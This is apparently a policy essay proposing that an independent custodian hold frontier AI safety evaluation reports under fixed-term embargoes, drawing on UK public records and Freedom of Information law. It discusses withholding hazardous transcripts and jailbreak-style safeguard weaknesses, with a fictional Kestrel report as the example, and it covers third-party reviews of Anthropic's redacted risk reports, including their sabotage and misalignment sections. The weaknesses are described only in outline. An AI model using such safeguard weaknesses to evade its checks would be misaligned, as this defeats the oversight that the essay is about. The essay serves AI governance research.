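# Fixed-term embargoes on frontier AI safety evaluations, with a custodian's review at expiry: the UK public records model

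## From the thirty-year rule to review under the Freedom of Information Act

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Developers and governments put these models through dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. In the UK, the government body that tests frontier models is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Publishing an evaluation report immediately carries a risk, because the detail that lets outsiders check a finding may also help someone cause the harm. But people rely partly on these reports to decide how far to trust a model, so there is also a reason not to withhold them permanently. One option is a fixed-term embargo, in which an independent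 custodian would hold the unpublished report for a period set in advance and review it when the period ends. The UK has long handled its own government papers in a similar way, though that system works differently from how people usually describe it.

### From fifty years to twenty

Until the late 1950s, no law required British government departments to hand their papers to the Public Record Office, now part of The National Archives, or to let the public read them. A committee under Sir James Grigg, a former head of the War Office, took up the problem in 1952 and reported in 1954. It proposed that departments choose which records to keep permanently, transfer them to the archive by the time they were 30 years old, and open them to the public at 50. Parliament adopted much of this in the *Public Records Act 1958*, which came into force on 1 January 1959. According to The National Archives'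 *History of the Public Records Acts*, the Act gave the public its first general statutory right to see such records.

Under Grigg's two time limits, a record could reach the archive when it was 30 years old and open to the public at 50, so for twenty years the archive might hold papers that almost nobody outside government could read. No later version of the general rule came as close to having a custodian keep a sealed report.

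From 1 January 1968, the *Public Records Act 1967* cut the closure period from fifty years to thirty, counted from the 1 January after a record's creation. Sir Alex Allan's *Records Review* (2014), a study of government record-keeping for the Cabinet Secretary, gives the example of a file whose last paper dated from 1973, which opened on 1 January 2004. Another batch of records opened every 1 January, and these occasions became known as the New Year's Openings, according to The National Archives' *The public records system*.

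Thirty years was only the default. The Lord Chancellor, the minister then in charge of public records, could set a longer or shorter period for any class of records, at the request or with the approval of the minister mainly concerned. The 1958 Act listed no grounds for using this general power and required no weighing of interests. A separate provision covered information that members of the public had supplied on terms that would make opening it a breach of good faith. Lord Chancellors regularly used the general power. The National Archives' catalogue entry for the relevant *Public Record Office* series lists 180 files of signed instruments varying the period, dated 1959 to 2002. An advisory council commented on departments' applications for extended closure, but only beforehand. John M. Taylor, a junior minister, told the Commons in a written answer (Hansard, HC Deb 20 January 1993 vol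 217 c260W) that the council had "never reviewed records after they have been closed". The old system therefore included no review by the council when a closure ended.

Since January 2005, the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* has given anyone the right to ask a public authority whether it holds particular information and, if it does, to receive it. The authority can refuse only on a ground set out in the Act. Most of these grounds are exemptions, which describe either a type of information or a harm that disclosure would do; a few others deal with matters such as costly or vexatious requests. A schedule to the Act removed the thirty-year bar and the Lord Chancellor's power to vary it. The Keeper of Public Records, who heads the archive, was left with a duty to provide facilities for inspecting whatever records the public has a right to see under the Act.

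From 2005, authorities could no longer refuse to release a record just because it was recent. The present law therefore has no embargo like the thirty-year rule, which matters to anyone adapting the British model for AI evaluations. A scheme that sealed a report for a set term and then tested it against exemptions would combine the fixed term of the old law with the exemptions test of the current one.

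The thirty-year figure survived as both the deadline for transferring records to the archive and the age at which certain exemptions ceased to apply. In October 2007 the Prime Minister announced an independent review of both, which Paul Dacre chaired. Its report of January 2009 recommended 15 years. The government chose 20, which its *Government response to the 30-year rule Review* said would better balance openness, affordability and the protection of information that could do harm if released too early. Neither number followed from a calculation. The Ministry of Justice's *Introduction of the Twenty Year Rule* (2012) recounts that the reviewers themselves thought neither case was "beyond argument" and the choice was a matter of judgement. Scotland, which has its own legislation, chose 15 years.

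Parliament enacted the change in the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, and ministers phased it in from 1 January 2013. For a decade, departments had to process two years' worth of files each year instead of one. The Ministry of Justice estimated that this first phase cost £34 million to £38 million and affected about 4.4 million paper records in central government. Ministers delayed the change for records going to local authority archives until they knew what it would cost.

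### Three clocks

People still speak of "the 20-year rule", as in the headline of a National Archives news item about a batch of Cabinet Office papers, *More than 600 government files released under 20-year rule*. The phrase is loose, because the arrangement involves several dates. The National Archives' *'20-year rule' frequently asked questions* pointed out, when the transition was about to start, that there were two rules, one in each Act. Even that is a simplification, because the Freedom of Information Act deals separately with when the public may ask for a record and when an exemption expires.

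The Public Records Act requires a department to transfer the records it has selected for permanent preservation within 20 years of their creation, unless a minister allows it to keep them longer. That minister was the Lord Chancellor until December 2015 and has been a Secretary of State since. Transfer changes who holds a record but does not by itself determine who may read it, so a file can arrive at the archive open or closed.

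According to The National Archives, members of the public can request information from whichever authority holds it as soon as the information exists. The same right covers a ten-day-old memo and a ten-year-old one, though the older memo may well be easier to get, only because fewer good reasons remain for refusing it.

Some exemptions do expire as a record ages. Under the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, a record becomes a "historical record" twenty years after the start of the year following its creation. Certain exemptions, including the one for the formulation of government policy, can then no longer apply to it. Other exemptions last longer, and some never expire. For this purpose, a file takes the date of its latest paper.

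The transfer deadline and the expiry of the first batch of exemptions both fall at twenty years because ministers wanted them to move together. The Ministry of Justice reasoned that departments could undermine the twenty-year deadline if they could still rely on every exemption for up to thirty years. It did not expect the expiries to change much in practice, since authorities seldom relied on the affected exemptions for papers more than twenty years old, though Cabinet minutes were among the exceptions. But the two dates are set by separate provisions, so a custodian scheme for AI reports could set them years apart or omit one.

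### The department reviews first

Decisions about which records to release usually come before a department transfers them to the archive, although people commonly assume that the archive decides after receiving them.

Officials begin by deciding which records are worth keeping. According to The National Archives, departments review paper records twice. In the first review, about five years after a record's creation, they destroy what has no value. The second comes close to the 20-year deadline, when hindsight makes the choice easier. Allan found that departments generally select between 2 and 5 per cent of their records for the archive, though the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office often send a much larger share.

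The department then carries out a sensitivity review of the files it has selected, looking for anything that an exemption might still cover. The reviewers are often former members of the same department who work part-time, and they read the riskier files page by page. The department can then keep a file if the minister agrees, send it to the archive closed if an exemption applies, or send it open. If only a name or a single page is sensitive, the archive advises redacting that and opening the rest. Cataloguing and delivery come only after this review, so the department has already made the main decision about a record by the time the custodian receives it.

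Under The National Archives' *Principles for determining the access status of records on transfer* (2016), a department that wants a record closed must specify which exemptions apply, why they apply, and how long the closure should last. The guidance is based on the premise that sensitivity fades with time, so the archive does not accept requests for permanent closure. A department that cannot name an opening date must name a date for reviewing the record, usually ten years later.

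Anyone may request a closed record at any time, so it can come up for review long before its date. When a request arrives, the archive has to review the record and consult the responsible department. Under a ten-year embargo, by contrast, a request made in the second year would fail. Some closed records open without a fresh review. According to The National Archives' *Procedures for closure on transfer* (2019), once an exemption has expired by law, the record becomes available automatically on the scheduled day. The term "closed" is office shorthand, and The National Archives' *Reclosure policy* notes that the Freedom of Information Act has no such category.

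The Ministry of Justice found that 95 per cent of preserved files from the 1970s were available to the public, some of them with redactions. *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Jeff James* (2015) records that officials from The National Archives gave the same percentage for files then being transferred. These figures are a poor guide to how many reports on dangerous capabilities would be opened. The 2015 figure leaves out the files that departments had kept back, which are the ones most like a hazardous test report. Allan found that 70 per cent of the closures in transferred records were for personal data, which suggests that reviewers have had much more practice at protecting privacy than at judging whether a technical document is still dangerous.

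### Exemptions and the public interest test

Lawyers sort the exemptions in two ways, and the two sortings cut across each other.

Exemptions differ in whether the authority has to weigh the public interest. If information falls within an absolute exemption, the requester has no right to it under the Act. Section 2 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* lists the absolute exemptions, which include those for court records, for information connected with the security bodies, and for information whose disclosure would be an actionable breach of confidence. All other exemptions are qualified, which means the authority must also apply the public interest test. It may refuse only if, on the facts of the case, the public interest in secrecy "outweighs" the public interest in disclosure. If the two are equal, the authority must disclose.

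Exemptions are also divided by how information qualifies for them. A class-based exemption covers all information of a described type, such as papers on the formulation of government policy, even if disclosure would be harmless. For a prejudice-based exemption, the authority has to identify a harm that would follow from disclosure or be likely to. The commercial exemption, as reproduced in Open Rights Group's *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, covers information whose disclosure "would, or would be likely to, prejudice" someone's commercial interests. The same section exempts trade secrets as a class.

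| | Class-based | Prejudice-based |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute** | Court records; information connected with the security bodies | Effective conduct of public affairs, but only for information that Parliament holds |
| **Qualified** | Formulation of government policy; trade secrets | Commercial interests; law enforcement |

To rely on an exemption that is both qualified and prejudice-based, an authority must show that disclosure is likely to cause harm and that the public interest in avoiding that harm outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The passage of time can cause it to fail either test. A class-based exemption depends on the type of document, which does not change with age, so policy advice from 1990 is still covered as policy advice. The public interest in protecting that advice may have disappeared, but only a statutory expiry date removes the exemption itself.

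In a scheme for AI evaluations, a class-based exemption for "dangerous-capability evaluations" would cover every page of every report, including those that give the number of testers. A prejudice-based exemption would require someone to explain what harm releasing a given page would cause. That is slower and calls for technical judgement, but it leaves less room for withholding material out of habit.

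The Act gives applicants a right to know whether an authority holds the information and a right to receive it, and exemptions can apply to each. An authority may therefore be able to refuse to confirm or deny that it holds something when a plain answer would reveal what the exemption protects. If the exemption is qualified, the authority must weigh the public interest separately for this refusal. For a lab or a government institute, the existence of a test on a particular weapon might be as sensitive as the result.

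The test can also depend on where a record is held. Information connected with the security bodies normally has an absolute exemption, which continues to apply if the information is in a historical record kept by the department. Under section 64 of the Freedom of Information Act, the exemption becomes qualified once that record is held at the archive.

### One file from 1990

To compare the old and new rules, suppose a department opened a file in 1990 and added nothing after that year. The file contains policy advice to ministers, a contractor's prices, and one page on weak points in a nuclear site's defences.

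If the old rule had lasted, the thirty years would have run from 1 January 1991, and the whole file would have opened on 1 January 2021 without anyone having to ask for it. Nobody would have had a right to see it sooner. If the department was worried about the page on the nuclear site, it would have had to ask the Lord Chancellor for a longer period.

Under the current law, from January 2005, when the file was about 14 years old, anyone could have requested it. The department would have considered each part separately. It could have withheld the policy advice if the public interest favoured doing so, and the prices if disclosure was still likely to harm the contractor and the public interest also favoured withholding them. A ministerial order, *The Public Records (Transfer to the Public Record Office)* (2012), set the end of 2016 as the transfer deadline for files from 1990. A companion order,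 *The Freedom of Information (Definition of Historical Records)* (2012), made them historical records from the same date. Before then, a reviewer would have read the file, seen that the policy exemption was about to expire, and concentrated on the prices and the page about the site.

| | Old rule, had it lasted | Present law |
|---|---|---|
| First date on which the public could ask for the file | 1 January 2021 | January 2005 |
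| Deadline for transfer to the archive | End of 2020 | End of 2016 |
| Policy advice | Opens with the file | Exemption expires at the end of 2016 |
| Contractor's prices | Open with the file | Exemption expires at the end of 2020, or sooner if no harm is likely |
| Page on the nuclear site | Opens with the file, unless the Lord Chancellor has set a longer period | The national security exemption has no expiry date, so the page stays redacted while that exemption applies |

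In 2016, the department would probably have transferred the file with the sensitive parts redacted and set a date in the 2020s to review the page on the site again. A single letter added in 1995 would have changed most of these dates, because the whole file would then have counted as a 1995 record. The transfer deadline and the end of the policy exemption would have moved to the end of 2019, and the commercial exemption would have remained available until the end of 2025.

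## What an evaluation report contains and what is withheld today

Parts of a dangerous-capability evaluation report can be sensitive for different reasons, as in the 1990 file, where a reviewer could open most of the pages and still hold back the one on the nuclear site. Some pages of the report could go on a website the same day, while others might help a reader build a weapon. Developers and government institutes already publish the safer parts and withhold the rest, but they follow their own rules and rarely say when the rest will come out or who has checked that it needs to stay secret.

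### One report in six parts

In this invented example, a company called Northmoor has trained a model called Kestrel. Before its release, a government institute spends three weeks testing whether Kestrel could help someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack.

The institute's report opens with the overall finding that Kestrel gives a beginner real help with one stage of a biological attack when its safeguards are switched off, but nearly always refuses when they are on. Score tables then compare Kestrel's results on 200 questions, with and without safeguards, to those of human experts. A long section contains the test questions and explains how the testers prompted Kestrel, what tools they gave it and how they marked its answers. One annex contains transcripts of the model's replies, some of which are accurate and hazardous. Another describes two weaknesses in the safeguards that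 can be used to get Kestrel to answer questions it should refuse. Northmoor has fixed one of them. The last annex contains confidential company information, including how much computing power Northmoor used to train Kestrel and how its filters work.

| Part | What a policymaker learns | What a rival developer learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall finding | Whether the model needs restrictions | Roughly how capable Kestrel is | Whether Kestrel is worth trying |
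| Score tables | How close the model is to a danger level, and how much depends on the safeguards | Where its own model is behind | Which tasks Kestrel does well |
| Test questions and method | Whether to trust the finding | A ready-made test, which it could also train on | Which problems experts think matter most |
| Transcripts | With expert advice, whether the answers are really dangerous | How Kestrel reasons and writes | The hazardous help itself |
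| Weaknesses in the safeguards | What Northmoor must fix before release | Flaws that its own model may share | A way past the safeguards, until Northmoor fixes it |
| Company information | Whether Northmoor's account of its safeguards is true | Design choices to copy | How the filters work |

For most decisions, a policymaker could rely on the finding and the scores, provided someone competent has checked the rest of the report. An attacker would gain most from the transcripts and the weaknesses. The weaknesses are useful only against Kestrel or models built like it, but anyone can follow the instructions in a transcript without access to the model.

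The institute can't publish the top of the table and withhold the bottom, though, because the parts of a report depend on each other. Outsiders can't judge the finding without some account of the method. And if Kestrel scores far higher with its safeguards off than on, an attacker can infer from the scores alone that the safeguards are worth breaking.

Information that mainly helps rivals is hard to separate from other information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a tester can sometimes work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it attaches to its outputs. Raw test data may therefore contain trade secrets that nobody meant to include. They also note that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They still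 conclude that evaluators should get more information, since details of a company's own tests and safeguards help outsiders find what the company missed. They think confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms can probably contain the risk. These measures cover evaluators' access and don't settle what the public may read afterwards.

### What AISI has published

AISI published its first test results in May 2024 and identified the models only by colour. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* lists red, purple, green, blue and yellow models from unnamed "major labs". Several models answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. All were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

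AISI released the Kestrel report's overall findings and approximate scores, but identified the models only by pseudonyms. A customer or regulator could do little with the knowledge that the "purple" model had weak safeguards. Readers also could not check whether AISI had tested the newest models, and a BBC editor was soon speculating in public about which ones it had missed.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) first public analysis of trends, draws on two years of testing and more than 30 systems. It mostly aggregates results, and many of its charts track the best score that any model had reached by a given date. AISI cautioned that it was not trying to compare particular models or developers. It described its methods in some detail. For example, the chemistry and biology question sets have over 280 questions each, and human experts scored 48 per cent in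 chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. AISI withheld the details of high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse".

Its treatment of safeguards is similar. AISI disclosed that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. For certain kinds of malicious request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. A minister can learn from the summary that safeguards can improve quickly, but a hospital can't use it to choose between the two models because it names neither.

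Sometimes the government also withholds whether a test took place. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models AISI is testing or can access, "due to commercial and security sensitivities". Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the exchange, including Narayan's assurance that AISI aims to publish results where it can. His reply has nearly the same effect as a refusal to confirm or deny under the Freedom of Information Act, though it was not made under that Act. The secrecy also seems to depend partly on the company, since the member treated Google DeepMind's arrangement as public knowledge.

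AISI and its ministers have explained each of these decisions in about a sentence. In those explanations, they gave no date for naming the models or releasing the tasks and mentioned no outside body that checks AISI's choices. Public records law may require AISI to keep the underlying reports, but AISI has not set a publication date for any of this material.

### Three tiers for biology

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* is the most explicit attempt by companies to sort the contents of a report by how widely they can be shared. The Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, was trying to balance public trust and scientific checking against two dangers: published details might directly help someone cause harm, and publicity might draw the attention of people who had not considered misusing AI. By default, information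 moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this is safe.

| Tier | Audience | Main contents | What it would cover in the Kestrel report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, outline of methods, main findings, limitations | Overall finding, headline scores, a harmless sample question |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis | Detailed scores, most of the method |
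| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets | Weaknesses in the safeguards, private test questions, training details |

A threat model is an account of who might do harm, how they would do it and what help they would need. The Forum does not list transcripts separately, but it restricts sample tasks with hazardous content to the lower two tiers, and Kestrel's most dangerous replies would presumably go there too. The second tier includes other developers, so the scheme protects better against attackers than against rivals. Northmoor would probably want to remove its trade secrets before sharing anything at that level.

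Of the eighteen categories on the Forum's list, eight can change tier depending on the results. For instance, a public report should normally name the model, but not if the tests have revealed an exploitable flaw that could greatly increase biological risk. The Forum adds that a developer whose model has crossed a danger threshold may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Some experts it consulted would ask for more openness than usual when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability, because the report should then contain less information that could cause harm.

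Withholding more detail when the results are bad is sensible for any single report. But if developers do this routinely, anyone, including an attacker, can infer bad results from a thin report. A rule that withheld the same parts of every report for the same period, whatever the result, would prevent this.

The Forum also comes nearer than anyone else here to proposing an embargo. Developers may share information about a specific vulnerability more widely once they have fixed it, "or after a preset amount of time (e.g., 12 months)". The Forum does not develop the idea, and "more widely" might mean trusted networks and not the public. The Forum gives nobody the job of checking, when the time is up, whether the flaw still works. Northmoor could therefore share its fixed weakness immediately and its unfixed one after a year, even if attackers could still use it. The time limit applies only to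 vulnerabilities, and the Forum suggests no release date for private test questions or detailed methods.

### What outsiders need to check a finding

Tiers limit what developers publish. Other researchers have started from the opposite end and asked how little a developer can publish before its findings become impossible to assess. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups, covering:

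- how the test relates to a real threat
- how its designers built and marked it
- which version of the model they tested, with what safeguards, and how they drew out its abilities
- how well the model did
- how well people did on the same test
- how the developer interpreted the results, including any notable disagreements

A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full and half a point for meeting it in part. The standard grades only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test of a dangerous model could get full marks as long as it let readers see that the test was bad.

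Many of the criteria require information that carries little hazard. One covers which scores would count as evidence that the model has, or lacks, the ability in question, and whether the developer decided this before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample answer from an imaginary developer that had registered a threshold of 60 per cent in advance, the level reached by undergraduates in science and technology. A score below the threshold would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems, while a score above it would be only minor evidence of that skill, and the developer would have to test further. A policymaker who knew this would read Kestrel's score tables quite differently.

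Sample questions are riskier, and STREAM allows developers to redact them. The example question omits the name of the organism and the characteristic at issue but keeps the outline of the task. The example answer also omits the laboratory steps, and it marks where text is missing and its approximate length, about 600 words in one place. A note places the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can see what kind of task the model completed without learning how to do it. This approach is more precise than assigning "test questions" to a tier, and closer to how The National Archives advises departments to treat a file with one sensitive page.

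If a developer thinks a detail is too sensitive for the public report, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which then supplies a statement for the report. The developer loses no marks for the omission. STREAM therefore provides for an outside reviewer, but none of its 28 criteria covers when the developer will publish what it left out. It has no equivalent of the opening or review date that a British department must set for a closed record.

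One STREAM criterion concerns which safeguards were active during testing. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should report results both with and without safeguards. Testing without them indicates how much harm someone could do after breaking through them or stealing the model, while testing with them shows how well they hold up in ordinary use. Either result alone can mislead. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be very dangerous without its safeguards, in which case its developer should guard it closely and not let anyone download it. Testing only without safeguards could show that a model has no dangerous abilities but miss that its safeguards hardly work, which will matter when its successor is more capable.

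Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four then-current models. They estimated each model's underlying knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused to answer, as a substitute for testing versions without safeguards, which the companies kept private. They then gave the models 39 dangerous open-ended requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge, with 70 to 75 per cent accuracy, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 per cent. A reader given only the accuracy results would have thought the two models equally risky.

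A developer might object that showing a model has no dangerous abilities is enough to show that it is safe to release, whatever its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing is also meant to help developers plan for later models. They concede that a version of a model without safeguards is itself a security risk, but say that developers can restrict access to it.

Bowen and colleagues recommend less disclosure than their title suggests. They say the public should learn, at a minimum, whether a model has crossed stated thresholds. Where more detail would be dangerous, the company should give its methods and full results in confidence to a government body, which would write a public summary. For Kestrel, the public would learn that the model crossed the threshold for biological risk with its safeguards off and stayed below it with them on. The government institute would both review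 and keep the exact scores. Bowen and colleagues do not propose a date for releasing them.

### Four levels of disclosure

By 2026 some evaluators had moved from testing models remotely to working inside AI companies. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees. They see far more than before, including more that they cannot publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of public disclosure for the evaluators' findings.

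At the lowest level of disclosure, the public does not learn that an assessment took place. This is the safest option for the company and might persuade reluctant developers to take part, but outsiders cannot hold developers to account. The next level is a statement that an assessment happened, with its purpose and dates. Charnock and colleagues warn that the public may wrongly take this to mean that the assessment found no problems. A summary report adds the scope, main findings, evaluators' access, limitations and recommendations, but not the detailed supporting evidence. A detailed report includes that evidence and the reasoning. It is the only one of the four that lets readers tell a well-supported conclusion from a tentative one, but it is also the most likely to expose vulnerabilities and trade secrets.

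AISI's colour-coded results of May 2024 were close to a summary report, but a summary report would also name the developer. In a January 2026 answer, Narayan kept any other tests at the lowest level of disclosure.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months, which the developer would have a narrow right to redact. The developer would have a limited time to correct factual errors and ask for cuts. Following a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, they suggest letting the developer remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. It could not remove a finding merely because the finding was unwelcome. The evaluators would keep editorial control and would state whether the cuts affected their conclusions.

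The scope of this right would depend mostly on the meaning of "commercially sensitive". A company could apply the term to nearly all of the last annex of the Kestrel report and to much of the method. The discussion of disclosure names nobody to settle disputes over whether a passage qualifies, though the two sides could publish their disagreement.

Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings altogether, as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would also let them hide bad findings. The paper recommends guarantees that developers cannot block findings.

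Earlier agreements gave developers more freedom than this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Their agreement allowed OpenAI to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered several companies, omitted some supporting context without marking where.

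The four levels describe how much the public learns when a report comes out. Quarterly reports would provide new information, but Charnock and colleagues do not suggest restoring what the developer cut from old reports. An embedded evaluator is a well-informed outside reviewer at publication, but has no role in deciding whether a redaction is still necessary a year or five years later.

### The redactions of November 2026

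Anthropic had been showing METR unpublished safety documents for some time. In 2025 it shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR reviewed the redactions as well as the report. METR (2026) did the same for a report on Claude Opus 4.6. These reviews gave the public an assessment by an outsider who had read both versions, which most of the practices above do not.

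This arrangement left a gap, because a reviewer who is asked only about redactions will miss evidence that was never in the report. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. Yet the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

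The terms of these reviews varied. For a review published in October 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic announced a closer arrangement the same month in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it might help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR was the first to receive employee-like access.

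The first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came on 5 November and examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

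The reasons behind the Forum's tiers mostly concern attackers, whereas Anthropic was keeping information from its rivals. It had an obvious commercial interest in the redactions, although anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to be safe could support them on safety grounds. Whether they would satisfy any legal exemption is a separate question. The narrow right in *Embedded Assessments* would probably have allowed them, since it covers commercially sensitive material.

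METR's agreement did protect readers in one respect, by letting METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. METR's account of the redactions gives no date on which Anthropic would lift or review them.

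A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared Anthropic's public statements with a private version of its August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), compares the two versions. In public, Anthropic had described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

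Reading that extra sentence would hardly have helped a rival train a better model, though the data behind it might have been useful. But the sentence changed the meaning of the published claim for policymakers. The public learned of the difference within about three months, only because an outside reviewer had read both versions and was allowed to discuss them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that review can replace publication. An auditor can verify a claim when there is an agreed way to measure it, as there is for financial accounts. The study of how AI systems might escape human control has no such methods yet, and Cotra argues that it cannot develop standards if everyone must rely on opaque judgement. METR's experience supports this. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and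 Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Other researchers could test those interpretations against later events only if Anthropic eventually released the evidence.

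## Placing a report with an independent custodian

An outside reviewer such as METR reads the unredacted report around the time of publication, but a custodian would still have it when the embargo ends. Some reports can already go to an independent archive under British law, though how they get there depends on who wrote them and who has a copy.

### Three reports on one model

Suppose three reports on Kestrel, a fictional model made by Northmoor, exist at the end of 2026. AISI wrote the first after running its own tests. Northmoor wrote the second and gave AISI a copy. Northmoor wrote the third for its managers and showed it to nobody outside the company.

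AISI's own report is the simplest case, because AISI is part of a government department and has no separate legal identity. It is less clear which department AISI belongs to. In October 2026, its website still described it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But in July, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) had announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office and that other departments would take over the science department's work. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), published in September, is consistent with the move having happened.

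AISI's reports keep the same status after the move, because the *Public Records Act 1958* covers the records of every government department. The responsible authority does change, so it would now be the Cabinet Office's job to review the Kestrel report and argue for keeping it closed.

Making AISI more independent could take its reports out of the public records system. According to The National Archives, the Act does not cover public bodies with their own legal personality unless legislation specifically adds them. A bill that turned AISI into such a body would need to add it to the Act's schedule, or its new reports would no longer be public records. The same applies to any new custodian. The National Archives' *How to identify a Public Records Body* (2012) asks the lawyers who draft such bills to consult the archive and include the amendment.

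The duty to transfer covers only the records a department selects for preservation. The department can destroy the rest or give them to another institution. Departments' obligation to document their work comes from the Civil Service Code, not the Act. AISI would have until 2046 to transfer a report written in 2026, but if it selected only the report, it could destroy the test transcripts long before then. A custody scheme for AI evaluations would therefore need rules on what to keep and when to open it.

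AISI's copy of Northmoor's second report is probably a public record once AISI has filed it. The 1958 Act defines departmental records as those "belonging to Her Majesty", and gives records "of, or held in" a department as a leading example. But if Northmoor had only lent the report and could demand it back, it could argue that the copy never belonged to the Crown.

The Freedom of Information Act has a separate test for whether an authority holds information. Under section 3(2), it does if it has the information "otherwise than on behalf of another person", or if someone else has it on the authority's behalf. *Information you hold for the purposes of FOIA*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the Act, explains how tribunals have read this. In the leading case, which concerned the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, the tribunal decided that information in an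 authority's possession falls outside the Act only if the authority holds it solely for someone else, and a higher tribunal agreed. There must be an "appropriate connection" between the information and the authority's work, which possession alone does not establish.

The ICO's factors include whether the authority can read the information, controls who else sees it, uses it for its own purposes and decides when to delete it. If AISI used Northmoor's report to plan its tests or advise ministers, it would hold the report, and would probably still hold it after Northmoor had withdrawn Kestrel. In 2017 the Court of Appeal found that the Department of Health still held a minister's diary after he had left office, partly because the department might later need to know whom he had met.

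The answer could change if AISI stored the report in a sealed file that its staff could not open. AISI would then probably hold the report solely for Northmoor, which the Act does not cover, so nobody could request the report under the Act. A company might like this arrangement, but a custodian that has to read the report at the end of the term and decide what to release could not use it. Having more control over the report also makes it clearer that the custodian holds it for its own purposes.

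The files of an independent office inside a public authority might count as the office's own. In a 2008 case, Hertfordshire County Council had tapes of a coroner's hearing. The council paid the coroner and provided the premises, but the tribunal found that it held the tapes solely for the coroner, an independent judicial officer with the legal power to decide who had access to them. The tribunal reached the opposite conclusion that year about files on complaints to the Visitor of the University of London, an official who settled disputes between the university and its members. Staff at the Privy Council Office handled the complaints, and the Visitor usually approved what they recommended. If an AI custodian worked from a department's offices, its files would count as its own only if it had its own legal powers and made the decisions itself. The public could then request those files under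 the Freedom of Information Act only if Parliament had also brought the custodian under the Act.

No public body has any claim on the third report. The *Freedom of Information Act 2000* applies to bodies listed in a schedule, bodies designated by ministerial order and publicly owned companies, and Northmoor is none of these. If AISI's staff had read the report at Northmoor's offices without taking a copy, AISI would hold their notes but probably not the report. But AISI would hold a report that a contractor had written for it and kept on the contractor's own computers, because the Act still covers an authority's information when it is stored elsewhere.

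| | Is it a public record? | Does a public authority hold it? | Is there a duty to transfer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
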